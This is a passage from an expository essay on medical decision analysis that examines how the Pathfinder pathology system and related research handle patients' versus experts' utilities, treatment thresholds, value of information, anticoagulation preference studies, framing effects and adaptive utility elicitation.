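| B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Threshold p* | 0.077 | 0.231 |

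Suppose both women have the same biopsy result and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. That probability is above the willing patient's threshold, so the program names Hodgkin's disease for her, but it is below the reluctant patient's threshold, so the program names mononucleosis for her. For the reluctant patient, naming mononucleosis has an expected utility of 0.92, while naming Hodgkin's disease has an expected utility of only 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.835.

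A program that used the willing patient's utilities for both would leave the reluctant patient worse off by 0.085, or 85,000 micromorts. The opposite mistake would leave the willing patient worse off by 0.015. Neither mistake could happen if the probability were below 0.077 or above 0.231, because both patients would then want the same diagnosis. The harm from using one person's utilities for other patients therefore depends on how often the evidence leaves a probability between those two values. In Heckerman's early test of 24 cases, most of the probability usually fell on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis, so cases in that range may have been a small minority.

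### Why Pathfinder does not name a disease

When Heckerman and colleagues, who built Pathfinder, replaced utilities that suited one patient with utilities that suited another, they found that the program's recommended diagnosis could "change significantly". They therefore did not allow Pathfinder to recommend diagnoses.

This finding shows that reversals happen, but not how common they are. The paper gives no number of cases, does not describe the patients, and calls the recommendations only "somewhat sensitive" to the utilities. The builders' decision was still reasonable, because a reversal between a benign infection and a cancer could do so much harm that even a few would be a good reason for caution.

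Researchers examined Pathfinder's probabilities more carefully in two studies, presented at successive conferences and republished in 2013. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) describes adding random noise to many of the expert's probabilities at a time and reports that even marginal noise made the diagnoses worse, which surprised the researchers. In a follow-up, Ng (2013) left every probability of 0 or 1 unchanged and made smaller changes near those extremes than in the middle. Slight variations then had little effect.

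The difference probably arises because a probability of 0 lets a single finding rule out a disease. If noise turns the 0 into a small positive number, the finding no longer rules the disease out. Together, the two studies suggest that Pathfinder could tolerate small errors in the expert's probabilities, provided that he was right about what was impossible. Neither study covered his utilities, for which the builders reported only informal comparisons.

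### Why the next observation depends less on utilities

Pathfinder still recommends what to look at next, and this also requires utilities. Its calculation starts from k₀, the diagnosis with the highest expected utility on the present findings. For each possible result r of a new observation, the program works out how much better the best diagnosis would then be than k₀. The value of information is the average of these improvements:

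VI = Σ_r p(r | findings) · [max_k EU(k | findings, r) − EU(k₀ | findings, r)]

Here max_k is the highest value over all diagnoses k. A result that leaves k₀ as the best diagnosis adds nothing to the sum, so an observation has value only if it could change the diagnosis. The program subtracts each observation's cost from its value and recommends the observation with the highest remainder. If no remainder is positive, it suggests that the pathologist stop and make a diagnosis.

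With the probability of Hodgkin's disease still at 0.1, the perfect test from the earlier example is worth 0.045 to the willing patient, because it would probably spare her needless treatment. The reluctant patient would go untreated without the test. The test has a 0.1 chance of revealing a cancer, and treating it would raise her utility from 0.20 to 0.70, so the test is worth 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.050 to her.

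The two patients' utilities favor opposite diagnoses but lead to nearly the same advice about the test. Both patients should have it if its cost is below 0.045, and neither should if its cost is above 0.050, so the advice differs only between those figures. In Pathfinder, a $200 laboratory test counts as 10 micromorts, or 0.00001, which is thousands of times too small to make the advice differ.

The two values are close partly because the probability is 0.1. At 0.2 the test would be worth 0.040 to the willing patient and 0.100 to the reluctant one, but both would still want it at any ordinary price.

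Pauker and Kassirer described this in general terms in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which replaces the one threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the testing threshold, treat at once above the test-treatment threshold, and test in between. If a perfect test itself reduces utility by T, testing is better than withholding treatment when p · B > T, that is, when p > T / B. It is better than immediate treatment when (1 − p) · C > T, that is, when p < 1 − T / C.

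If a test carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of death (T = 0.001), the willing patient should have it whenever her probability of Hodgkin's disease is between 0.0017 and 0.980, and the reluctant patient whenever hers is between 0.0020 and 0.993. The advice to the two patients differs over only about 1 per cent of the range of probabilities, compared with 15 per cent when they must decide about treatment without the test.

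Pathfinder's builders made a second version of the program with very crude utilities. A diagnosis scored 1 if it and the patient's disease were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise. This version often recommended similar observations to the version with Nathwani's utilities. That result persuaded the builders to rely on one person's utilities for recommending what to observe.

The crude version treats missing Hodgkin's disease as no worse than giving chemotherapy to someone with mononucleosis. It also assigns no harm to missing a curable infection such as syphilis, as long as the program names another benign disease. If the recommendations stay the same after a change that large, ordinary differences between patients' utilities probably don't affect most recommendations.

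But the study was informal, and the paper gives no numerical results, no count of the cases tried, and no criterion for calling two recommendations similar. Pathfinder shows the pathologist several observations at a time, four in the published consultation, and two lists can look alike even if their first items differ. The recommendations must also have differed in some cases. Once only benign diseases are left, the crude utilities give every further observation a value of zero, while Nathwani's may still favour looking for an infection that antibiotics would cure.

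The builders suggested that utilities matter less here because the calculation also depends on other factors, including how informative an observation is and how much it costs. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not guarantee agreement. A perfect test would suit everyone, but most features seen under a microscope are far from perfect, so patients with different thresholds can need different features. The next table shows this with two invented features, with the probability of Hodgkin's disease again at 0.1.

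| Feature | Cases of Hodgkin's disease that have it | Cases of mononucleosis that have it | Value to the willing patient | Value to the reluctant patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding feature | 100% | 80% | 0.009 | 0 |
| Confirming feature | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0.010 |

Observing the excluding feature helps only the willing patient, who avoids needless treatment if it is absent, because she then cannot have Hodgkin's disease. If it is present, the probability of Hodgkin's disease rises only to 0.12, which is still too low for the reluctant patient to want treatment. The confirming feature helps only the reluctant patient, who would accept treatment if it were present, since its presence proves Hodgkin's disease. Its absence lowers the probability only to 0.082, which is still above the willing patient's threshold, so she would be treated either way.

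A program with the willing patient's utilities would therefore recommend looking for the excluding feature, while a program with the reluctant patient's utilities would recommend looking for the confirming feature. If only the confirming feature were left to observe, the willing patient's program would advise stopping. I chose the figures to produce this result, and the builders' experience suggests that it is not typical. Still, recommendations about evidence can depend on values just as diagnoses do, and a study of how often this happened would have been worthwhile.

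### The choice passes to the pathologist

Pathfinder lists the remaining diseases in order of probability but does not give a diagnosis, which keeps Nathwani's utilities out of the final decision. A pathologist who reads "mononucleosis 0.9, Hodgkin's disease 0.1" must still write a report, and a physician must still decide whether to treat the patient or wait.

It is easiest for the pathologist to write down the first disease on the list, which is the most probable one. With two diseases, this means diagnosing Hodgkin's disease only when its probability is above 0.5, a threshold far higher than either patient's. If the probability were 0.4, the pathologist would write "mononucleosis", although both the willing and the reluctant patient would be better off with a diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease. The willing patient would lose 0.21 in expected utility and the reluctant patient 0.11. Either woman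 would do better with a program that used the other's utilities than with a pathologist who chose the most probable disease.

A more careful pathologist would weigh the consequences, but by his own values. He might also worry about embarrassment or a lawsuit, concerns that the builders had tried to keep out of Nathwani's answers. Djulbegovic and colleagues think it likely that physicians act on different thresholds and that this helps explain why medical practice varies so much. Two hospitals could receive the same probabilities from Pathfinder and treat similar patients differently, and nobody would have written down the thresholds they used.

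In the longer term, the builders wanted the patient and all her doctors, from the primary physician to the radiotherapist, to choose the treatment together, perhaps using an expanded Pathfinder that contained a shared model of the decision. If that had been normal practice, withholding the diagnosis would have been clearly right, because the probabilities would have gone to people who could ask the patient what she wanted.

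The choice was fair even without that, since a surgeon could mistake a recommended diagnosis for the most probable one. But the builders removed the only explicit utilities from the decision and gave the pathologist nothing to use instead. Printing the treatment threshold for a few kinds of patient next to the probabilities would have shown when the choice of treatment depended on the patient's wishes.

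### Blood clots and newborn jaundice

Djulbegovic and colleagues give figures for a threshold that changes with the patient's values. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot in a deep vein or in the lungs and has completed 6 or 12 months of treatment. Continuing an anticoagulant makes another clot less likely but bleeding more likely.

Let M be the risk of another clot without the drug, R the proportion of clots that the drug prevents, and H the added risk of bleeding. Let V be how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. The drug prevents a clot with probability M · R and causes a bleed with probability H, so continuing is worthwhile when M · R is greater than V · H. The threshold for M is therefore

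M* = V · H / R

In the trial they used, 42 of 594 patients (7.1 per cent) on a placebo had another clot, compared with 8 of 602 (1.3 per cent) on the drug rivaroxaban, so R is 81.2 per cent. They put H at 4.8 per cent.

| How bad a bleed is compared with a clot (V) | Continue the drug if the risk of another clot is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad (1) | 5.9% |
| Three-quarters as bad (0.75) | 4.4% |
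| One twenty-second as bad (0.045) | 0.3% |

The threshold varies by a factor of about 20, but this changes the advice for only some patients. A patient with the placebo group's average risk of 7.1 per cent is above all three thresholds and should continue the drug whichever of these values she holds. For a patient whose risk is 3 per cent, the advice depends on her values.

The table stops where a bleed and a clot are equally bad. Some patients consider a bleed worse than a clot, and Djulbegovic and colleagues mention that some would tolerate no extra bleeding to prevent a clot. By their formula, a patient with average risk should stop the drug if she thinks a bleed is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a clot. The advice for the average patient is therefore less secure than it looks from the table.

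The same example shows that a threshold can change even when nobody's values do. If the analyst defines the disease as the new clot, and also uses the 7.1 per cent risk of a clot to measure the harm of the disease, the calculation counts the clot twice. The threshold becomes 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), or 83 per cent. Djulbegovic and colleagues reject this figure as implausible and recommend treating the patient's tendency to form clots as certain, which leads to the formula above. Anyone checking a program's utilities needs to know how its builders defined the disease and each outcome.

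IctNeo, the system for newborn jaundice, has more than one value that can be varied. Gómez and colleagues included sensitivity analyses in their work on the system, and a simple one can be calculated here from the formula that Bielza and colleagues published. Suppose that a treatment costs a quarter of the maximum on the system's cost scale, would certainly prevent the worst injury from bilirubin, and everything else goes perfectly. The table gives the probability of that injury above which the treatment is worthwhile.

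| Weights | Treat if the probability of injury is above |
|---|---|
| As published, with cost and injuries equal at 0.109 | 38% |
| Weight of injuries doubled | 24% |
| Weight of cost cut to a tenth | 8% |

Doubling the weight of injuries does not halve the threshold, because the formula multiplies the concerns together and changing one weight also changes how strongly they interact. A parent who learned that the worst outcome on the scale was brain damage would probably find all three thresholds far too high. The published weights produce the least acceptable threshold, which supports the suspicion that the three doctors were asked about cases too extreme to imagine.

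The program chooses among several rounds of treatment, each with its own risks, so these figures are not its recommendations. But they show that advice about a baby with a 20 per cent risk of severe injury could depend on how much weight three doctors gave to financial cost.

### Asking only what could change the advice

The examples so far mostly change one value at a time, which can miss a reversal. Suppose the probability of Hodgkin's disease is 0.1. The program still names Hodgkin's disease if only the willing patient's utility for needless treatment changes, from 0.95 to 0.94, or if only her utility for promptly treated Hodgkin's disease changes, from 0.80 to 0.73. If both change, mononucleosis becomes the better diagnosis. *Sensitivity analysis in influence diagrams* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2003) covers both how far the solution depends on a single utility or probability and how robust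 it is when several change at once.

The same kind of analysis can make elicitation much shorter. Nathwani's utilities took 60 hours to elicit, but a doctor choosing between two treatments does not need a patient's complete utilities. Norman (2007) described a method that calculates a "preference region" for each strategy, the set of values for which that strategy is best. The analyst then only has to find which region contains the patient's values.

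At a probability of 0.1, Hodgkin's disease should be named for any patient for whom 0.1 · B is greater than 0.9 · C, which means B must be more than nine times C. The ratio is 12 for the willing patient and about 3.3 for the reluctant one. A doctor could choose correctly for either of them by asking whether missing the cancer would be more than nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The *two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* similarly combines the clinician's estimate of the probability of disease with the patient's own utility for her current health.

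If several treatments were still possible, the doctor would have to ask more questions, though usually far fewer than the hundreds Nathwani answered. A greater difficulty is that few people could say confidently whether one misfortune is nine times as bad as another. It would be more natural to explain both treatments and ask, "Would you have chemotherapy if there were a one-in-ten chance that you had Hodgkin's disease?" Decision analysts usually prefer to break a choice into parts because people find the parts easier to judge, but here only one comparison is left, so the patient might as well make the decision herself.

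## How patients' utilities differ from clinicians'

Pathfinder's reliance on one pathologist would matter little if most patients had roughly the same utilities as he did. Albert reports that Kassirer, defending medical decision analysis in 1976, accepted that one person's utilities do not strictly apply to another, but thought they would often be the same and that an imperfect analysis was still much better than informal reasoning. Most analysts of the time relied on a similar assumption, because they usually took the utilities from the same physicians who supplied the probabilities. Other researchers tested the assumption by questioning patients and comparing their answers with doctors' answers or with standard practice.

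### Lung cancer and the risk of dying at once

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery can offer better five-year survival and a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy, but some patients die from the operation. The patients were strongly averse to risking immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival figures for both treatments, radiotherapy appeared to be the better choice for several patients.

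A treatment with a shorter life expectancy can be the better one. In an example with invented figures, immediate death has a utility of 0 and ten more years of life has a utility of 1.

| | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Dies at once | 10% | 0% |
| Lives two years | 50% | 75% |
| Lives ten years | 40% | 25% |
| Life expectancy | 5 years | 4 years |
| Expected utility if two years are worth 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
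| Expected utility if two years are worth 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.775 |

Someone who values every year equally gives two years a utility of 0.2 and should choose surgery. A patient who most wants to see her daughter finish school might give them 0.7, so she would accept at most a 30 per cent risk of immediate death for a chance of ten years instead of two. She should choose radiotherapy, as should anyone who gives two years a utility above 0.6.

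A surgeon who judges treatments by five-year survival is also using a utility function. It assigns 1 to every patient alive after five years and 0 to everyone else, so dying on the operating table counts as no worse than dying four years later.

The same three researchers found a similar conflict in cancer of the larynx, where radiotherapy preserves normal or nearly normal speech but fewer patients survive than after surgery. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) questioned 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 managers, and calculated that about 20 per cent would choose radiotherapy to keep their voices. A rule that always maximised survival would have given about seven of the 37 the wrong treatment. However, the volunteers were imagining having the cancer, as Nathwani had imagined having Hodgkin's disease.

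### How much bleeding is worth preventing a stroke

Both cancer studies compared people's values with standard practice, which depends on many things besides doctors' values. A more direct test is to give patients and doctors the same facts and ask both groups to choose. Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues did this in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (2001) for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The anticoagulant warfarin prevents many of these strokes but sometimes causes serious bleeding. Aspirin prevents fewer strokes but also causes less bleeding.

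The researchers interviewed 63 physicians in Nova Scotia who treated the condition and 61 patients whose heart disease put them at high risk of developing it. They excluded patients who had already taken warfarin, because people tend to interpret new information in favour of decisions they have already made. Picture charts described the strokes, the bleeding and the inconvenience of treatment. Everyone started from the same baseline, in which 12 of 100 untreated people would have a stroke within two years and three would have a severe bleed.

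The interviewer asked patients whether they would take warfarin and physicians whether they would recommend it. To find the smallest benefit that would justify the drug, the interviewer fixed the number of severe bleeds on warfarin at five and varied the number of strokes. The first chart showed warfarin preventing all 12 strokes, the second showed it preventing only one, and later charts kept alternating between high and low benefits until they reached the point where the answer changed. In a similar procedure, the interviewer fixed the benefit and raised the number of extra bleeds, up to 22.

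| Mean answer per 100 people over two years (standard deviation) | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes warfarin must prevent | 1.8 (1.9) | 2.5 (1.6) |
| Fewest strokes aspirin must prevent | 1.3 (1.3) | 1.6 (1.5) |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 (7.1) | 10.3 (6.1) |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 14.7 (8.5) | 6.7 (6.2) |

The two groups differed significantly on every question except how many strokes aspirin must prevent. The gap in how much bleeding they would accept was probably larger than the table shows, because 57 per cent of the patients accepted all 22 extra bleeds with warfarin and might have accepted more.

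These figures allow a rough estimate of the error from using a physician's answer in place of a patient's. For a physician and a patient picked at random from the study, the average squared difference between their answers about bleeding with warfarin is about 138. The gap between the two groups' means contributes 50, differences among patients 50, and differences among physicians 37. The typical error is the square root of 138, or about 12 bleeds per 100 people, which is more than the average physician would accept in total. Using the average patient's answer for everyone would cut the typical error to about 7, and reducing it further would require asking each patient.

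The study does not directly measure how accurately physicians judge what patients want, because the physicians were not trying to guess this. A doctor may also refuse to recommend a drug he would take himself, because he would feel responsible if his prescription caused a bleed. Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues (2008), in *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, published a plan for separating these motives. They planned to show patients and clinicians the same decision boards, and to randomly assign some of the clinicians to answer as if they were recommending a treatment.

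In a commentary on the Nova Scotia study, the primary-care researcher Tom Fahey pointed out other possible biases. One interviewer saw all the patients and another saw all the physicians. The patients' interviews averaged 64 minutes and the physicians' 25, partly because only the patients went through a consent procedure and a test of mental function. None of the patients had experienced a stroke or a severe bleed. These factors could account for some of the gap between the groups, but they hardly explain why individual physicians' limits ranged from one extra bleed to 22.

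Later work also found that patients and physicians weighed these harms differently. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between treatments with different risks and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each risk mattered to them. The 152 patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the weight of a major bleed outside the skull, and the 164 physicians' weights differed from theirs. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*, a recent experiment of the same type by Wang, Lu and colleagues, found that patients in China, Taiwan and South Korea would accept more non-disabling events in return for a lower risk of death or disability. The patients agreed much less about how they wanted to take the drug.

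Such experiments give everyone the same probabilities, unlike ordinary consultations. A patient may refuse warfarin because she minds bleeding more than her doctor does, or because she overestimates how often it happens. A utility should reflect only the first reason. Systematic reviews such as *Patients’ and clinicians’ perceptions of oral anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation* (Osasu, Cooper and Mitchell, 2021) cover perceptions of the drugs in general, so they are a less direct guide to setting a program's utilities.

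### Advice from patients' own utilities

Protheroe, Fahey and colleagues (2000), in *The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation*, also calculated what each patient's utilities implied. They drew a random sample of 260 people aged 70 to 85 with atrial fibrillation from eight general practices in Avon, in the west of England. Of the 195 eligible, 97 took part. The researchers put each patient's own utilities and risks into a decision tree.

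The calculation favoured an anticoagulant for 59 of the 97 patients (61 per cent). Published guidelines would have recommended treatment for considerably more. The kappa statistic for agreement between the calculation and the guidelines was 0.25 or less, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The patients' prescriptions matched their utilities even less well. Of the 59 patients whose utilities favoured warfarin, 28 had no prescription for it, while 17 of the other 38 did. (The abstract describes these 38 as preferring the drug too, but this must be a slip, since 59 and 38 make up the whole group.) Prescriptions therefore agreed with utilities in 52 of the 97 cases, or 54 per cent. Assigning the same number of prescriptions at random would have given about 50 per cent agreement. Some of the doctors may have had medical reasons that the tree left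 out, but it is hard to believe they did in nearly half the cases.

In Nova Scotia, patients were keener on anticoagulants than physicians were, while in Avon, patients' utilities favoured the drugs less often than guidelines did. Both results can be true because physicians' practice could differ from the guidelines, and many physicians at the time prescribed less warfarin than the evidence seemed to justify. *Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) compared patients' thresholds from several studies with the guidelines and found that the two often differed.

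Fahey wrote that differences between patients' and professionals' preferences are difficult to predict and vary in direction and size from one condition to another. A builder therefore cannot estimate patients' utilities by eliciting an expert's and applying a fixed correction. Patients with lung cancer feared the treatment more than standard practice allowed for, while patients at risk of atrial fibrillation feared it less than their physicians did.

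### Differences among patients with the same illness

Patients also differ widely from one another, so replacing the expert's utilities with an average patient's would remove only the gap between the groups. Nease and colleagues (1995) studied people with angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. Doctors grade angina by how much it limits activity, from class I, the mildest, to class IV. Using the time trade-off, the researchers found a 33 per cent chance that a patient in class II was more bothered by the symptoms than a patient in class III or IV.

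That chance would be zero if the class completely determined how bad people found their angina, and 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Severity is therefore a poor guide to utility. The researchers also reported that random error in the answers did not account for the variation. They concluded that guidelines for heart disease should depend on each patient's preferences and not on severity alone.

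In *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes*, Robinson and colleagues used standard gambles to elicit utilities from 57 patients and found similarly wide variation.

| Outcome | Median utility | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| Severe stroke | 0 | 0.189 |
| Mild stroke | 0.675 | 0.641 |
| Major bleed | 0.880 | 0.841 |
| Warfarin, managed by a hospital | 0.984 | 0.941 |
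| Warfarin, managed by a general practitioner | 0.986 | 0.948 |

At least half the patients thought a severe stroke was no better than death, but others gave it a high enough utility to raise the mean to 0.189. The median loss of utility from taking warfarin under a general practitioner's care was 0.014, but the mean loss was 0.052, because some patients disliked it far more than the rest. A builder who stored the mean would treat warfarin as almost four times as bad as the typical patient found it, but storing the median would ignore the patients who strongly disliked it. The researchers recommended using the figures for decisions about groups, and only as a starting point for exploring an individual's preferences.

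Even the median for warfarin is surprisingly low. A utility of 0.986 means the patient would accept a 1.4 per cent risk of immediate death, or 14,000 micromorts, to avoid taking the drug. At his own price per micromort, Nathwani would have paid $280,000 to avoid that risk. Warfarin treatment involves regular blood tests and may last for life, so it could be a serious burden. But many people struggle with very small probabilities, and some of these patients may have named the smallest risk that seemed sensible.

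### How the question changes the answer

The answers from Nova Scotia call for similar caution. Patients accepted an average of 17.4 extra bleeds when warfarin prevented eight strokes per 100 people, and 14.7 when aspirin prevented three. If a bleed is equally bad whichever drug causes it, patients should accept far fewer to prevent three strokes than to prevent eight. If we ignore the drugs' inconvenience, the warfarin answers imply that a bleed is 0.46 times as bad as a stroke (8/17.4), and the aspirin answers imply 0.20 times (3/14.7).

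The burden of warfarin's blood tests cannot explain the difference, because the same patients would have taken the drug to prevent fewer than two strokes. The limit of 22 bleeds may explain part of the difference, since many patients reached it in both scenarios. But the physicians' implied figure also fell, from 0.78 to 0.45, even though most of their answers about warfarin were below the limit. Both groups seem to have had a rough idea of how much bleeding was tolerable and adjusted it too little when the benefit changed.

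Different elicitation methods can also lead to different treatments. Devereaux and colleagues cite a study that interviewed the same patients in two ways. One was a probability trade-off like their own, in which patients choose between whole treatments. The other was a decision analysis, which elicits patients' utilities for each outcome and uses them to calculate the best treatment. The recommendations varied significantly with the method. When the patients saw both results, more than twice as many said they would rely on the trade-off as on the decision analysis.

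This is awkward for programs like Pathfinder, which need separate utilities to combine. Patients may prefer a choice between whole treatments because it feels familiar, and an unfamiliar calculation may still be right. But the decision analyst claims to work out what the patients themselves want, so their rejection of the result is some evidence against it. The decision tree may have left out something they cared about. In another decision analysis that Devereaux and colleagues mention, the advice depended on how people felt about the monitoring that warfarin requires, and for virtually all patients who did not mind it, the advice was to take the drug.

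Utilities also depend on how the interview is conducted. In a standard gamble, the interviewer usually changes the risk step by step until the patient's choice changes. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) cites research showing that the final utility depends on the order of the steps. People make the most mistakes when the risk is near the point where their choice changes, which is where the interviewer needs exact answers. Nathwani answered questions for about 60 hours, although practitioners told Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

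Living with a treatment or its effects may also change patients' answers. In one study that Devereaux and colleagues describe, patients who had already chosen warfarin needed only a small reduction in strokes to justify taking it. In another, patients who were not taking it wanted a larger reduction than those who were. Patients taking warfarin may have learned that it was easy to live with, or they may have chosen it because they were already willing to accept it for a small benefit. They may also have been defending their decision, the explanation the researchers favoured. Experience does not always make patients more tolerant. Fahey cites evidence that patients who had bled because of warfarin rated their quality of life significantly lower.

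The evidence on repeated questioning is more reassuring. Devereaux and colleagues interviewed each person only once, but they cite several studies in which people's thresholds remained stable over time. A stored utility is useful later only if the person's answer is stable. A stable answer can still be wrong, because the same wording can push a person towards it each time.

### Whether there is a utility to record

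These results support a more basic objection to encoding anyone's utilities, which is that people may not already have the preferences that elicitors assume they can uncover with good questions. Someone who has never thought about a year of chemotherapy, for example, may construct a preference during the interview from whatever the question makes prominent, and the number in the program would then be partly a product of the interview.

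McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) provided some of the best evidence for this in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Different groups saw the same results presented in different ways. Surgery was substantially more attractive under each of these conditions:

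- The researchers named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified.
- They gave life expectancies instead of the probabilities of surviving to various times.
- They described the probability of living instead of the probability of dying.

The effect of naming the treatments need not be irrational, since the word "surgery" conveys scars, pain and the hope of removing the tumour. Life expectancy leaves out the timing of deaths, so it hides the immediate risk that the lung-cancer patients of 1978 had feared most. The last effect is the hardest to defend, because a 90 per cent chance of surviving an operation is the same as a 10 per cent chance of dying from it, and expected utility theory does not allow preferences to depend on which one the doctor mentions.

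All three effects appeared in all three groups, including the physicians, so medical knowledge does not prevent them. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer an expert's utilities to a patient's. If anything, it is a stronger objection to using the expert's, because a program may apply one expert's answers, distorted by these effects, to thousands of people.

One reply from decision analysts is that people compare serious and trivial things all the time. Albert, who doubted whether everyone could rate life and death on the same scale as lost working days, also noted that people risk death whenever they go kayaking or drive a car. These examples show that people make such trade-offs, but not that they make them consistently, since someone may drive without thinking about the risk and still refuse a much safer vaccine.

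Another reply is that elicitation can help people form better preferences. McNeil and colleagues suggested that bias would diminish if physicians and patients knew about the effects of wording. A doctor can give the chances of living and of dying together, and an interviewer can point out contradictory answers and let the patient think again. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the preference is new, as long as the patient still endorses it after seeing its consequences. But the analyst has to decide which contradictions to raise, and a tired patient may settle for whatever answer ends the interview.

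Analysts can also do without exact utilities. With Norman's preference regions, they only need to know which strategy's region a patient's values fall in. Albert describes an analysis that assigned no utilities at all. It listed the expected hospital days, days off work, amputations and deaths under each treatment, so that the decision maker could choose. He thought this would work only for a few options with tangible results, which excludes a program that has to compare dozens of diseases.

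The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a utility as a precise measurement, especially when a small change would reverse the advice. But patients still have preferences worth recording. Random error did not explain the differences among patients with angina, and most patients minded a stroke much more than a bleed when their preferences were measured by several methods. A program can use such information if it also represents how uncertain the information is.

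### Predicting utilities from earlier patients

Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and their colleagues at Stanford developed a way to elicit a patient's utilities with far fewer questions. Their example was prenatal testing for Down's syndrome. Both diagnostic tests then available carried a risk of miscarriage, and the usual advice was that all women over 35 should have one of them. The researchers found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with the condition, so a single rule would rarely suit everyone.

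Asking each woman to value every outcome was impractical because the model had more than 70 realistic outcomes, each combining features such as the test, the state of the fetus and the chance of a later pregnancy. Interviewers in this field managed about ten outcomes an hour, so one woman's utilities would have taken more than seven hours. If the features contribute to the total utility in separate groups, 27 numbers are enough, but eliciting them would still take nearly three hours.

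*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, first presented in 1998, described an early way to elicit a patient's utilities with fewer questions. The method starts with a database of complete utility functions from earlier patients and groups those patients so that a single strategy is close to the best for everyone in a group. A new patient then only has to answer enough questions to show which group she belongs to.

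The method of 2000 replaces the groups with a probability distribution over all the utilities that a new patient might have. The program learns the distribution from earlier patients and then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the average of each uncertain utility.
2. It estimates the expected loss, which is how much worse this strategy is, on average, than the one that would suit the patient's true utilities.
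3. If the expected loss is below a limit set in advance, it stops and recommends the strategy.
4. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information and updates the distribution with the answer.

The loss resembles the inferential loss in Pathfinder's evaluation, but here the uncertainty is about the patient's values. To estimate the loss, the program draws many possible utility functions from the distribution, finds the best strategy for each and averages the losses.

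To illustrate the steps with the Hodgkin's disease example, suppose that 70 per cent of earlier patients were like the willing patient and 30 per cent like the reluctant one, and that a new patient has a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease.

| | Name mononucleosis | Name Hodgkin's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if she is like the willing patient | 0.92 | 0.935 |
| Expected utility if she is like the reluctant patient | 0.92 | 0.835 |
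| Average, weighted 70 to 30 | 0.92 | 0.905 |

If the program asked nothing, it would diagnose mononucleosis. There is a 70 per cent chance that this diagnosis would lose the patient 0.015 in utility, so the expected loss is 0.0105. One question can remove that loss: "Would you accept a 10 per cent risk of death to avoid needless treatment for Hodgkin's disease?" The reluctant patient would accept and the willing one would refuse, so the answer determines which diagnosis the program should give. If the probability of Hodgkin's disease were 0.3, both types of patient would want the same diagnosis, so the expected loss would be zero and the program would not ask.

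In the real model a utility can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the program has to evaluate only a few. As one utility rises, each strategy's expected utility changes in a straight line, and the most valuable question is always about a point where two strategies' lines cross. In the willing patient's case, the lines for the two diagnoses cross when needless treatment has a utility of about 0.933. The program can also switch outcomes after each answer, while in an ordinary standard gamble the patient keeps answering questions about the same outcome until they reach their exact limit, where people's answers are least reliable.

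Like Pathfinder, the program looks only one question ahead. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* instead treats the whole interview as a sequence of decisions and weighs the effort of each question against the improvement in the final advice.

The method depends on who is in the database. Only 69 of the 180 patients whom Robinson's group approached agreed to take part, and about half of the eligible patients in Avon did. People who dislike imaginary gambles with death may have unusual attitudes to risk, and a database would contain few of them. The database would also preserve any effects of how the original interview questions were worded.

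Because the first step averages utilities, the program in the example names mononucleosis even though 70 per cent of similar patients would want the other diagnosis. The reluctant minority would lose more from a mistake, which outweighs the majority's preference. Comparing these losses assumes that 0.01 means the same to both types of patient, which the axioms of expected utility do not guarantee.

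A limit on the average loss can also leave unusual patients unprotected. Suppose that only 1 per cent of earlier patients were like the reluctant one and that the program stops when the expected loss is below 0.001. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.085 = 0.00085, so the program would diagnose Hodgkin's disease without asking anything. One patient in a hundred would lose 85,000 micromorts, although the program could have identified her with a single question.

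## What happened in clinical use and in trials

A few decision-theoretic systems reached working doctors, and several trials tested advice on real patients. The results need careful reading because a doctor can use a program without accepting its advice, and can accept the advice without endorsing the values behind it. For example, if a biopsy put the probability of Hodgkin's disease at 0.3, both the willing patient and the reluctant one would want treatment, so we couldn't tell from either woman's acceptance whose utilities the program contained.

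### Pathologists with and without Pathfinder

By 1992, practising pathologists were using Intellipath, the commercial version of Pathfinder, and trainees were learning from it, according to Heckerman and colleagues. The project was meant for both groups. In *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology*, Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues describe their practical goal as helping pathologists learn, teach and diagnose with a personal computer. The approach eventually spread to about 20 types of tissue, according to *Pathfinder*, a Stanford University teaching slide.

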